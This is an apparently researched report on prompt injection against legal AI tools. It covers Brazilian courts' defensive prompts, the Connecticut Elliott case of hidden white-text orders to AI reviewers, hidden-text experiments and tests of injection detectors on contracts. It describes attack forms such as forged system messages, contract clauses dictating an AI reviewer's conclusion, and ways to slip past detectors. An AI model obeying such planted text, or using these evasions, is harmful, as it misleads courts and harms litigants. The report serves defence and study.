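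Rules 6 and 7 protect personal data and the protocol itself. The model should mask taxpayer numbers and similar details, and must refuse any request in a document to reveal or suspend the protocol. Only the user can revoke it, by typing an exact phrase. CIJAC published the full text, including that phrase, so anyone can put it in a petition. The phrase should have no effect there, but only if the model distinguishes the user's words from the petition's, and prompt injection exploits failures to do so. Acre adopted both PSPIJ and the Minas Gerais prompt, which causes a smaller problem because the Minas Gerais prompt calls for taxpayer numbers that PSPIJ instructs the model to mask.

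Rules 5, 8 and 9 require the model to check its own work. It may not invent legal sources and must mark any citation taken from a party's document as unverified. Before answering, it must check that it has done the task the user set, that every citation has a traceable origin and that it has not presented a party's words as its own. It must then reread the answer as an outside auditor would. A clerk can look up the marked citations, but the rereading protects less because the same model does it with the hostile text still in the prompt.

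The last two rules concern human supervision. Rule 10 requires the model to present drafts as proposals that the user must review in full, and rule 11 requires it to ask if the user's request seems to conflict with something in the documents.

### How well defensive prompts work

Neither CIJMG nor CIJAC reports how often attacks succeed with and without the recommended prompts, so the size of the benefit is unknown. TRF5 acknowledges in the protocol that this kind of screening produces false alarms and misses real attacks, and that sophisticated attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many known defences. It states that Claude since version 3.5 and ChatGPT since GPT-4 tend to follow the hierarchy well, but it provides no measurements and recommends a local test before routine use.

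A court could take several hundred old petitions, add hidden commands to copies of them, and run each copy through its AI system with and without the defensive prompt. If attacks succeeded in 40 per cent of the runs without the prompt and 4 per cent with it, the prompt would have cut successful attacks by nine-tenths. The attack would still succeed in 16 of every 400 hostile petitions.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. Suppose none of 300 independent attacks succeeds. The highest true success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, satisfies

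(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 1 per cent. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A lawyer can paste PSPIJ into the same commercial chatbot the court uses and revise a hidden command until it works.

On 9 June 2026, the CNJ's plenary unanimously approved *Nota Técnica* (2026) for all the courts it supervises. The note warns that very short tests can create a false impression of security, and recommends varied scenarios, attacks that adapt to the defence and regular retesting.

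The best argument for defensive prompts is practical. CIJAC points out that judges and staff can use PSPIJ immediately, without waiting for a supplier to change its product. The prompt costs almost nothing, and it may well stop crude commands like the one in Parauapebas. Its main danger is that a clerk who sees the confirmation "security protocol active" may read the petition less carefully.

### What a false alarm could cost

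The final step in the Minas Gerais prompt goes beyond defence to punishment. If the model detects an injection, it must add a chapter to the draft decision condemning the party who inserted the text, setting the fine at the legal maximum and ordering letters to the bar and criminal prosecutors. In Parauapebas, the maximum would have been about R$168,500, twice what the judge imposed. The judge there fined only the lawyers, whereas the prompt condemns the party.

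This step conflicts with the rest of the note. CIJMG tells judges never to delegate the merits to AI, yet this step leaves the model to find that misconduct took place and identify who is responsible. CIJMG also says a judge must warn a person before imposing this kind of fine, and suggests first asking the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, but here the model would draft the condemnation before anyone had asked.

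Honest filings could easily trigger an alarm. PSPIJ lists a request to rule for the claimant as one of its warning signs, but almost every petition contains one. Transcripts of phone messages can contain invisible characters because some emoji are built with them. A lawyer who reports an opponent's hidden command has to quote it, as the bank's lawyers in Ibirité may have done, and a model could flag the complaint as an attack.

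The rarity of real attacks makes this worse. Suppose a model with a defensive prompt falsely flagged one in a thousand of the filings that the Superior Tribunal de Justiça scanned. Even if it caught all 40 confirmed cases, only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. If there were 400 real cases and it caught them all, one alarm in 16 would be correct.

Most judges would presumably check before signing. A judge who didn't could impose the maximum fine on an innocent litigant, who would then have to appeal and might face a criminal inquiry. Even a judge who deleted the chapter would have read the case under a heading that accused one side of fraud.

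The CNJ proposes a safer procedure in which the court certifies in the case file what the system detected, identifying the document, the type of content, the system's response, the time and the model version. The judge decides on any sanction. The CNJ also suggests blocking or flagging phrases such as "I condemn" in the output of tools meant only for summaries or research. In such a tool, this filter would catch the chapter that the Minas Gerais prompt requests.

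Certification gives the parties a record they can contest. IAB's *Indicação nº 61/2026 Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2026), a proposal within the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, lists the need for such safeguards as one of three points for study. It calls for standards for identifying and recording hidden commands while preserving each party's right to respond.

### Filters and a second model

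CIJMG asks the state court's AI committee to study three technical measures. One is a hardened system prompt that tells the court's AI to ignore any instruction in the parties' documents. This is also a defensive prompt, but it would protect every user, including those who forget to paste one in.

Another recommended defense is a content filter that removes metadata, hidden text and suspicious formatting before a document reaches the model. This is stronger protection because the model cannot follow a command that it never receives. But many scanned documents have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and a crude filter would delete the only text the model could read. Deletion would also destroy evidence that the accused lawyer might need.

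The CNJ therefore recommends separating suspicious text from the visible text. The model works from the visible text, while the system preserves the suspicious passage, records why it was set aside and lets a person review it. Ideally, separate software does this before the AI application receives anything. That software would have to keep details that ordinary text extraction discards, such as font size, colour, contrast and position, and it would not stop commands written in visible text.

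The CNJ also recommends filtering the model's output. Fixed rules can catch a password or a passage from the system prompt, because a programmer can specify these in advance. They cannot recognise when a summary omits an important argument, so the CNJ calls output filters necessary but insufficient.

CIJMG's third proposal is an "auditing AI", a second model that checks the first one's work for manipulation, bias and invented facts. An auditor that reads only the first model's summary cannot detect omissions, but one that also reads the petition is exposed to the same hidden command. Showing the auditor only the petition's visible text avoids part of this problem.

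The benefit depends on whether the two models fail on the same documents:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(auditor fails, given that the first has failed)

If a hidden command succeeds against the first model in one of every 20 attempts, and the auditor misses one in 20 of those cases, a bad summary gets through once in 400 attempts. If the auditor is a copy of the first model and misses half of those cases, a bad summary gets through once in 40 attempts. The centre gives no test results for such an auditor. The CNJ accepts secondary models that score the risk of an answer, but only as an addition to fixed rules and human supervision.

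The CNJ suggests that a summary contain set fields, such as the main facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a page reference for each. This format would help both the auditor and the clerk, because an empty or unsupported field is easier to notice than a gap in fluent prose.

### What Resolution 615/2025 requires

The binding rules predate these notes. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts 12 months from publication to bring existing systems into compliance. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended the article that set up the judiciary's national AI committee. Several of Resolution 615's general duties apply to prompt injection, although it has no specific rule on the subject.

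The rules of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) ban AI systems whose results people cannot revise. A judge may use generative AI for support but remains fully responsible for the decision, and must be able to examine and correct the output and the data behind it. The CNJ later acknowledged that this review can become a formality in busy courts unless staff can see the sources, logs and suspicious passages.

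The resolution classes drafting supporting texts on a judge's instructions as low risk, and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high risk. Courts may not use private, external AI systems to reach such conclusions. The sanction chapter in the Minas Gerais prompt seems to fit the high-risk category better, because the model reaches the conclusion before the judge has considered the facts, though a judge could argue that the chapter is just a draft. If it is high risk, a judge who used the full prompt in a private chatbot account would break the CNJ's rules.

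Security requirements include encryption, access controls and keeping each court's data separate. Courts may not put confidential documents into private, external AI systems unless someone has first anonymised them or technical safeguards protect the data. PSPIJ's masking rule does not satisfy this condition, because the chatbot receives the document before it masks anything.

The CNJ requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs where technically possible, partly to identify malicious use. A court's internal system must also automatically record when generative AI helped to draft a judicial act. The judge can choose whether to mention this in the decision, so a litigant reading it may not learn that an AI summary was involved.

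Courts must report adverse events to the national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying them, with the causes and the corrective measures. Only incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or services count as adverse events. A court that blocks a hidden command before it does harm may not have to report it, so the committee could miss early attempts that would help other courts prepare.

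## White text in a Connecticut lawsuit and how hidden text is detected

On 6 August 2026 the Connecticut Superior Court punished a man for hiding instructions to AI systems in his filings, and cited the Parauapebas ruling as a comparable case. Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found no American decision on such conduct, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instructions were never tested on court software. The case shows how one judge treated an attempt, but experiments are needed to determine whether hidden text changes what a model writes.

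### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who has no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. The chief clerk refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that has missed a required step. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". It contained white text under the heading and again at the end, in 3-point type, a quarter of the usual 12-point size. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to work towards undoing the clerk's refusal. Another filing from the same day contained a shorter version.

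The hidden text was noticed because both filings had more blank space than Elliott's others. Reports differ on who noticed it. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court, while Harris Beach Murtha and Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say that Spader spotted it himself while reading the filings on paper. The court wrote in its order that "the Court" identified the text, and American judges commonly use that phrase for themselves, so the second account is probably right. In both accounts a person found the text by eye, with some luck, since the same words in a margin or underneath a picture would have left no gap.

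Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in one filing, and on the morning of the hearing he added a greeting that he hoped nobody could see and a concealed link to a comic video. None of this was addressed to an AI, but it did not help his defence.

At the hearing he called himself a "dutiful citizen" who was auditing the court's AI. Some orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He later told 404 Media that the instruction would either confirm that the court had an AI reviewer or, if it had none, never be discovered.

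The first prediction had already failed when Elliott made the argument. The second leaves out the harmful possibility that a model follows the hidden instructions and nobody notices. Elliott would then have received a favourable order with no sign that AI had been used. Someone running a real audit would have asked for something harmless and recognisable, such as an odd word in the output, but Elliott asked for the ruling he wanted. Spader did not find his explanation credible.

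The judge compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, meaning contact with a judge without the other side's knowledge, which leaves that side unable to respond. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), Spader added that Elliott could have addressed any AI openly, in visible text, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. Connecticut's new AI rules cover AI output, such as invented citations, so the judge relied on the good-faith certification that every filer makes and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

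The comparison fits an instruction meant for a court's software, but it fits less well when the reader is the defendant's lawyer, because a message to an opponent is not a secret approach to the judge. Spader covered both situations by treating the instruction as aimed at any tool a reader might use, and by punishing the attempt.

He made limited use of AI himself, translating the Brazilian ruling with Google's Gemini and checking his authorities with an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw. A court that keeps AI away from the parties' filings can therefore still give a model text from other sources. If the Brazilian ruling quotes the hidden command, he also gave that command to Gemini when he had the ruling translated.

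Elliott must now file everything in person, on paper, at the clerk's office. He paid no fine, unlike the lawyers in Brazil, and his lawsuit continues. Printing removes white text, metadata and invisible characters, and the law firm Alston & Bird concludes that paper filing prevents further prompt injections. Elliott objected that light-grey text could survive when a clerk scans the paper. A scanner can indeed record a shade that a reader overlooks, and printing does not remove instructions in ordinary black type.

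### Opponents' tools and the patent office

About a year before the decision, *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* by Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, described almost the same attack. He had read about white text in academic papers that seemed designed to influence automated reviews, and wondered whether litigants would copy it. He imagined hidden text causing a summary to ignore one side's argument, a compliance check to approve a defective filing, or a scheduling tool to move a case to the front of the queue. He called this a thought exercise, hoped he was wrong, and acknowledged that suppliers might already strip out hidden text.

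Schlegel was worried about courts, but lawyers may be more exposed. Before an American trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes in enormous numbers, and the receiving firm may use AI to sort them. A hidden instruction to label an email irrelevant could keep anyone at the firm from reading it. Spader named an opponent's documents, witness statements and expert reports as places where such instructions could be hidden. Outsiders would also be less likely to find them, because documents that the parties exchange mostly stay private, whereas 404 Media could download Elliott's motions from the court's website and find the hidden text itself.

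Bush and Gray argue that a lawyer who fails to screen such material, or to verify important output, may breach the duties of competence and supervision. They see a similar danger at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners search with an AI similarity tool and applicants pay extra if they don't file the main parts of an application as Word files. A competitor can submit earlier publications to an applicant's file, and could hide text in them. Because a similarity search matches documents by their content and does not follow instructions, hidden technical vocabulary would be more likely to distort its results than a hidden command. The command becomes dangerous once someone asks a language model to summarise the file.

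### Whether models obey hidden text

In August 2026, 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe. The article describes one test and does not name the model version. The clerk had already refused the same request, so the motion may have been poor enough to fail with or without the hidden text. The reporters do not describe testing a clean copy. ChatGPT's account of what influenced it is also weak evidence, like the self-report that the Minas Gerais prompt requires. A busy clerk might also never ask the question that prompted the disclosure. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models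 pointed out hidden instructions and others did not.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They made PDFs containing trivial arithmetic questions, such as 1 + 2, with four possible answers. One version had an instruction at the top, in white text, to skip the question and give a particular answer. A second version had the same instruction in black, and a third left it out. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, three of which reason at length before answering.

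The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer required by the line, out of five wrong answers tried on one multiple-choice question.

| Model | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 3 |

Visible instructions misled more models than hidden ones. A service that copies the text layer gives the model the same words in both versions, and GPT-4o's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3 obeyed every instruction in black text and none in white, so the white text may never have reached it, perhaps because the service read an image of the page. In that case, its score on white text reflects how the service imports files and does not measure the model's resistance. Because o3 comes from the same company as GPT-4o,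 it probably received the white text and disregarded it, though it once failed to pick any of the four answers.

The experiment's tables give only one answer for each combination, too few to show how much a model's answers vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed both of the wrong visible instructions on a true-or-false question, although it looks immune in the table. On files with two questions that supposedly had no added line, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered "Z", which was not among the choices. Z was one of the answers specified in the added lines, so a mislabelled file or leftovers from an earlier chat may have contaminated the comparison. The inference about DeepSeek's file import is therefore tentative.

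Guo and colleagues also tested a short defensive prompt that told the model to ignore any instruction in the PDF that would lead to a wrong answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the single questions correctly every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed visible instructions on the true-or-false question. These results give some support to the Brazilian courts' approach, while the courts' own notes provide none. However, the prompt described the exact attack in the file, and nobody had adapted the attack to get around the prompt.

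Arithmetic is also easier to defend than legal summarization. A model can easily work out that 1 + 2 = 4 is wrong, and so can any reader. A lawsuit has many acceptable summaries, and a hidden instruction only has to make the model's version slightly one-sided, so the reasoning models' good scores on arithmetic may not carry over.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

The quickest way to check for hidden text is to copy all the text in a document and paste it into a plain-text editor, where white letters turn black and tiny letters appear at normal size. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* exposed Elliott's text in a similar way, using a word processor. This is practical for one suspicious motion, but a court with thousands of filings needs software that runs an equivalent check on every page.

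Such software first extracts the text layer, along with each character's size, colour and position. It then draws the page as an image, as a screen or printer would. White letters on a white page don't appear in the image, and neither do letters outside the edge of the page or underneath a photograph.

The next step is optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program identifies letters from their shapes in an image. Its success with small type depends on the number of dots per inch (dpi) in the image:

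height in pixels = type size in points × dpi ÷ 72

At 300 dpi, 12-point type is 50 pixels high and Elliott's 3-point type is about 12, though even capital letters are shorter than that. At 100 dpi, 3-point type is only about 4 pixels high, too few to form most letters. OCR on a low-resolution image can therefore miss tiny black text that a person with a magnifying glass could read.

The software then aligns the two versions of the page word by word. Words that appear in both are ordinary. Words that appear only in the OCR version usually come from a stamp, a photograph or a scan. Words that appear only in the text layer are suspicious, because a program can read them but a person looking at the page apparently cannot.

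OCR makes mistakes, so the software should not raise an alarm over every mismatch. If OCR misreads one word in 100, a nine-page filing with 400 words a page would produce about 36 false mismatches. If the software flags only runs of five or more unmatched words, and the errors are independent, fewer than one such filing in a million would trigger an alarm by chance. Real errors cluster around smudges, tables and handwriting, so the true figure would be much higher. Elliott's hidden passage would still stand out because it was over 40 words long. An attacker who knew the rule could split a command into four-word fragments and scatter them through the document. The software can make this harder by also counting all the unmatched words in the document.

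This comparison works better on scanned documents than a search for white letters does. Bush and Gray warn that invisible text can be legitimate, as in the layers that make scans searchable or help blind readers. In a legitimate scan, the invisible words match the picture. If someone has replaced them with different words, the comparison shows the difference, whereas a colour check detects the same kind of invisible layer in the original and the altered file.

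Some hiding places need separate checks. The software may remove zero-width characters when it tidies the text for comparison, so it has to search for their character codes directly. Metadata such as the title, author and keywords doesn't appear on the page, so the software has to read those fields separately. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* also advises litigators to inspect document styles, since a Word file can mark text as hidden. The software should also flag unusually small type and text that nearly matches its background, even if OCR can read them.

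A person should then review each flagged passage beside an image of the page. Most flags will probably have ordinary explanations, such as a leftover template or a badly scanned exhibit. Until that review, the software can set the passage aside, as the CNJ recommends.

### What OCR import blocks

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* says that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, runs imported Word and PDF documents through OCR, which captures only text that the human eye can see. If so, hidden instructions in white or extremely small type would never reach the model. The article gives no test results.

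Thomson Reuters is right in principle, because if letters and background are exactly the same white, the image contains nothing for OCR to recognise. Harris Beach Murtha contradicts this, stating that text extraction picks up every character regardless of colour, whether it uses a parser or OCR. When Guo and colleagues gave their models screenshots of two of the PDFs, none of the models could see the white line. The sample is tiny, but this is the expected result.

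The law firm's warning may still apply to some products. Many document programs use OCR only on pages that have no text layer and copy the stored characters, including any white text, from the rest. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise OCR even if its product still reads white text. Thomson Reuters says that CoCounsel processes imported Word and PDF files by OCR, which would prevent this if it applies to every page.

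The claim about the human eye goes too far, because software can distinguish shades that people cannot. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a letter at 250 on a background of 255 is practically invisible to a reader, but a program that increases the contrast before recognising letters might recover it. Software might also read black type that is too small for people if the image has a high resolution. Elliott's remark about light-grey text therefore applies to CoCounsel as much as to the clerk's scanner.

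A court or law firm could test in an afternoon which kinds of hidden text reach its AI assistant. It would put a different made-up word in each hiding place in a document: white type, several shades of grey, 3-point type, the area under a picture, the metadata and a false text layer behind a scan. It would then ask the assistant to list every word in the document. Any made-up word in the list would show that text hidden that way gets through. A missing word would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might have received the word and left it out. Inspecting the imported text directly, if the supplier allows it, would show for certain.

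If OCR import drops a hidden passage without warning, nobody learns that a party tried to cheat, and the opponent has nothing to show the judge. Thomson Reuters writes that software should flag hidden text and let a person decide, and calls this a standard it is building toward, but the import it describes only leaves the text out. Comparing the OCR output with the text layer would flag the hidden text, though this requires keeping both versions.

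None of this stops a visible instruction. If Elliott had put his request to AI models in black text in a last-page footnote, OCR would have read it correctly, the two versions would have matched, and CoCounsel's model would have received it along with the rest of the motion. In the arithmetic experiment, black text was the more effective kind. Catching visible instructions requires a detector that examines the meaning of the text.

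## Injection detectors tested on legal contracts

A detector screens text for likely prompt injections before the main language model reads it. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier scores each passage from 0 to 1 and treats any passage above a chosen threshold, usually 0.5, as an attack. The system can then drop the passage, stop work on the document or alert a person. Detectors are cheap, and an office can add one without changing its main model.

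Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives (alarms on harmless text) but lets more attacks through. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, measured both kinds of error for eleven freely available detectors. They write that nobody had previously published a false positive rate for such detectors on legal contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, a contract-review company.

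### The contracts and the planted attacks

In the scenario studied, a company receives a contract drafted by the other side and asks a language model questions about it. The main question is whether the contract contains service-level commitments, such as a guarantee that a website will be available 99.9 per cent of the time. A customer that writes strict commitments into its draft might want the supplier's tool to report that there are none.

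The researchers used 683 confidential contracts, mostly software subscriptions and service agreements, from a working contract-review service. They added 510 contracts from CUAD, a public collection of agreements that companies filed with the American securities regulator. The median length was about 6,400 tokens in each collection.

Because most detectors accept only short texts, the researchers split each contract into non-overlapping passages of 512 tokens, a little under 400 words. The median contract had 13 passages and the longest had 358. For two detectors, Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender, they used passages of 2,048 tokens, as the makers advise. They counted a contract as flagged if any passage scored above 0.5.

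Nine of the planted attacks direct the review. Two are plain orders to ignore earlier instructions and give a fixed answer. One imitates a system message claiming that an earlier stage has settled the question, and another forges the markers that separate the document from the operator's instructions. The remaining five are in the language of contracts:

- a drafting note that tells review tools what to record
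- two clauses in which the parties "agree" what any AI reviewer shall conclude
- a clause that names itself as the only source a summary may cite
- a clause that declares the subject out of scope for any summary

Three more attacks contain no instructions. Two claim that lawyers for both sides have already approved the relevant terms, and the third claims that those terms are in a side letter and excluded from review.

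The researchers inserted each attack into 60 contracts from each collection and compared every altered contract with its original. They did the same with two harmless texts, an ordinary clause about notices and a request that AI reviewers mention the agreement's effective date. A detector that reacts to the harmless texts is responding to the edit itself or to any mention of AI.

### What the detectors caught

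The false alarm columns give the percentage of clean contracts that each detector flagged at the usual threshold of 0.5. The other two columns give the percentage of the nine review-directing attacks that each detector still caught after the researchers reset the threshold so that only 1 per cent of clean contracts would be flagged. An asterisk marks results they consider unstable because many scores were tied near 1.

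| Detector | False alarms, private | False alarms, CUAD | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4 | 100.0 | 0.0* | 3.0* |
| deepset | 91.4 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 2.0* |
| TestSavant | 78.6 | 78.0 | 1.3* | 6.3* |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt Guard 1 (Meta) | 17.4 | 6.1 | 2.8* | 23.5 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4 | 11.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
| PIGuard | 8.6 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 31.3 |
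| Wolf Defender | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger (Meta) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller (Meta) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Five search patterns | 0.3 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

None of the eleven detectors is good enough to screen contracts. DistilBERT and deepset flagged every contract in CUAD. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 never raised a false alarm, but it caught only one or two of the 540 attacked contracts in each collection.

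The last row shows the results of a text search for stock phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. It caught two of the nine attacks, evidently the two plain orders. No detector both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

Horizon Labs detected the most attacks, but part of its lead comes from detecting edits, including harmless ones. Heimann and colleagues measured how consistently an altered contract scored above its original, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. On the private contracts, Horizon Labs reached 0.898 for attacks and 0.833 for the harmless insertions.

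A firm also can't safely choose a detector by testing it on attacks that target a single question. When the attacks were rewritten to target a question about confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score on the same measure rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### Why contracts are hard to screen

Contracts, like court filings, are full of sentences that resemble injection attacks. A clause that begins "notwithstanding any other provision" overrides the rest of the document. Contracts also use "shall" to give orders, definitions to assign special meanings to familiar words, and a standard closing clause to cancel the parties' earlier agreements. Some may also contain legitimate directions to AI reviewers.

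This resemblance explains only some of the false alarms. The researchers built 504 test sentences from five harmful requests and one harmless one, varying the addressee, verb, opening and topic. Adding the stock command to ignore previous instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.90. The "notwithstanding" opening barely changed most detectors' scores, but it raised ProtectAI v2's by 0.46, as much as the stock command did, which may account for many of that detector's false alarms. DistilBERT and deepset simply flag almost any contract text longer than about 20 tokens.

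Legal wording did more to make the attacks hard to detect. Among the detectors that correctly passed most clean contracts, none recognised more than two of the five attacks written in contract language, even without a contract around them. These detectors were better at recognising blunt attacks in isolation but could miss them in a full passage. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four blunt attacks on their own, but only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them.

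Most detectors responded more to an instruction's wording than to its purpose. Seven of the eleven gave lower scores to instructions addressed to an AI system than to the same instructions addressed to "you". PIGuard flagged 61 per cent of the test sentences that asked for something to be omitted from the output, but no more than 21 per cent for any other kind of harmful request. Its detection rate fell sharply on new attacks written by a language model that had not seen the originals. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models fine-tuned to resist injection. Adding a single token common in attacks increased their false refusals by up to 50 per cent.

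The kind of text a detector trained on also matters. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors, including many of the same ones, on the records that AI agents get back from tools such as calendars and banking systems. Horizon Labs wrongly flagged none of these records in one collection and 0.7 per cent in the other, compared with 15.4 per cent of the private contracts. Contracts are longer, so it has more chances to err on each one. But it reads text in long passages, and a typical contract fills only about four, so an error rate of 0.7 per cent per passage would lead it to wrongly flag less than 3 per cent of such contracts. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the contracts' language and layout.

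Liu found that Horizon Labs had trained on documents and tool records with planted instructions, which resemble the records in the test. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, PIGuard caught 95 per cent of the attacks in a benchmark that supplied some of its training material, but only 2 per cent in another.

Detectors also wrongly flagged legal text other than contracts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained their own detectors and tested two of them on harmless passages from different fields. Both flagged about 25 per cent of the passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, but almost no medical text. One uses only the frequency of words and word pairs, so legal vocabulary alone can trigger it. The other detector's false-alarm rate varied widely between training runs, so its average is only a rough guide. This test is closer to a court's work than the contract study, but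 it used only 250 harmless legal passages.

### Language models as detectors

A general language model can also screen passages. Heimann and colleagues asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, whether each passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. The prompt told them to judge this by whom the instruction targets and what effect it would have. Opus scored 1.000 on the paired measure in both collections, and Haiku scored 0.982 on the private contracts and 0.969 on CUAD.

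Haiku did poorly on the harmless request to mention the effective date, flagging it in 80 per cent of the private contracts. The researchers therefore tried a cascade, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On the private contracts, the cascade caught 90 per cent of the review-directing attacks. It raised no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless request, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

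The evidence on false positives is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes its rates as covering every contract, but Haiku's rates of 1.67 and 5.00 per cent cannot come from 683 and 510 contracts. They match one and three false positives in 60 contracts. If Opus's reported rate of zero is also based on 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, so although the results show that a model can recognise them in contract language, the cascade's performance against an attacker who adapts is unknown. Like the auditing AI proposed in Minas Gerais, the cascade has to read the hostile text, so an attacker who knew about it could include instructions aimed at it.

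### False statements that give no order

The detectors failed almost completely on the three attacks that only make claims. Apart from DistilBERT and deepset, which flag nearly everything, only Prompt Guard 1 flagged any of them in isolation, and it flagged just one. Inside a contract, it flagged that one no more often than the harmless insertions. The researchers had classed these attacks as outside a detector's job because they do not tell the reader to do anything. The language models detected some of them, and Haiku detected more than Opus.

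The experiment did not include plain false statements. The sentence "this agreement contains no service-level commitments" is true in some contracts and false in others. A detector that scores one passage cannot tell which, because the evidence is in another clause, perhaps thirty pages away. Heimann and colleagues treat this as a verification problem, to be solved by checking each answer the review tool extracts against the text it cites.

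That check is not enough if the tool cites the false sentence, because the sentence does support the wrong answer. The tool also has to search the rest of the contract for clauses that contradict the sentence, and show the sentence and those clauses to the lawyer responsible for the review.

The lawyer may then have to resolve a legal question, such as whether a clause stating that there is no remedy for service failures misdescribes the contract or is a valid term that removes the remedy. If a clause states that the lawyer's own side has already approved something, the lawyer should ask the colleague who supposedly approved it. If it refers to a side letter, the lawyer should ask for the letter.

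Job applicants already use this kind of attack. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of 196,682 résumés. More than 90 per cent of the injections contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills or invented experience. Comparing the text layer with the visible page would expose this hidden material, but not a false sentence in visible type.

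### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate that seems small for one passage can be large for a whole contract. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean passages, and a clean contract has 50 passages whose errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 39.5 per cent. For a contract with 13 passages, the median in the study, it is about 12 per cent. To keep the rate for the 50-passage contract down to 1 per cent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one passage in 5,000.

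False alarms tend to cluster in particular contracts, because passages by the same drafter share a style and layout. Fewer contracts are therefore affected than the formula predicts, since it assumes independent errors, but the same ones may be flagged repeatedly. For one detector, the choice of contract explained 97 per cent of the variation in scores, regardless of what the researchers had inserted. A company with a long, heavily formatted standard contract could face delays every time it sent it out.

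The rarity of attacks creates a separate problem. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings, of which 10 contain an attack. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean filings:

real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4.3 per cent

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend about 35 hours finding nine attacks. There is also about a 41 per cent chance that 20 alarms in a row are all false, and a clerk who has just dismissed 20 is likely to only glance at the next one.

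Attacks may be much rarer than this. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça confirmed a rate of one attack in 150,000 filings. At that rate, about one in 3,300 of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Zhang and colleagues tested existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained injections. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9 per cent of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés. PromptArmor's alarms were correct 58 per cent of the time, but it caught only seven injections.

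Staff should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to read the passage, not as evidence against whoever filed it. In the example with 10,000 filings, a tool that blocked everything it flagged would delay about 200 honest parties. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a human lawyer instead of blocking the review, and warn that frequent false alarms will make the lawyer less attentive.

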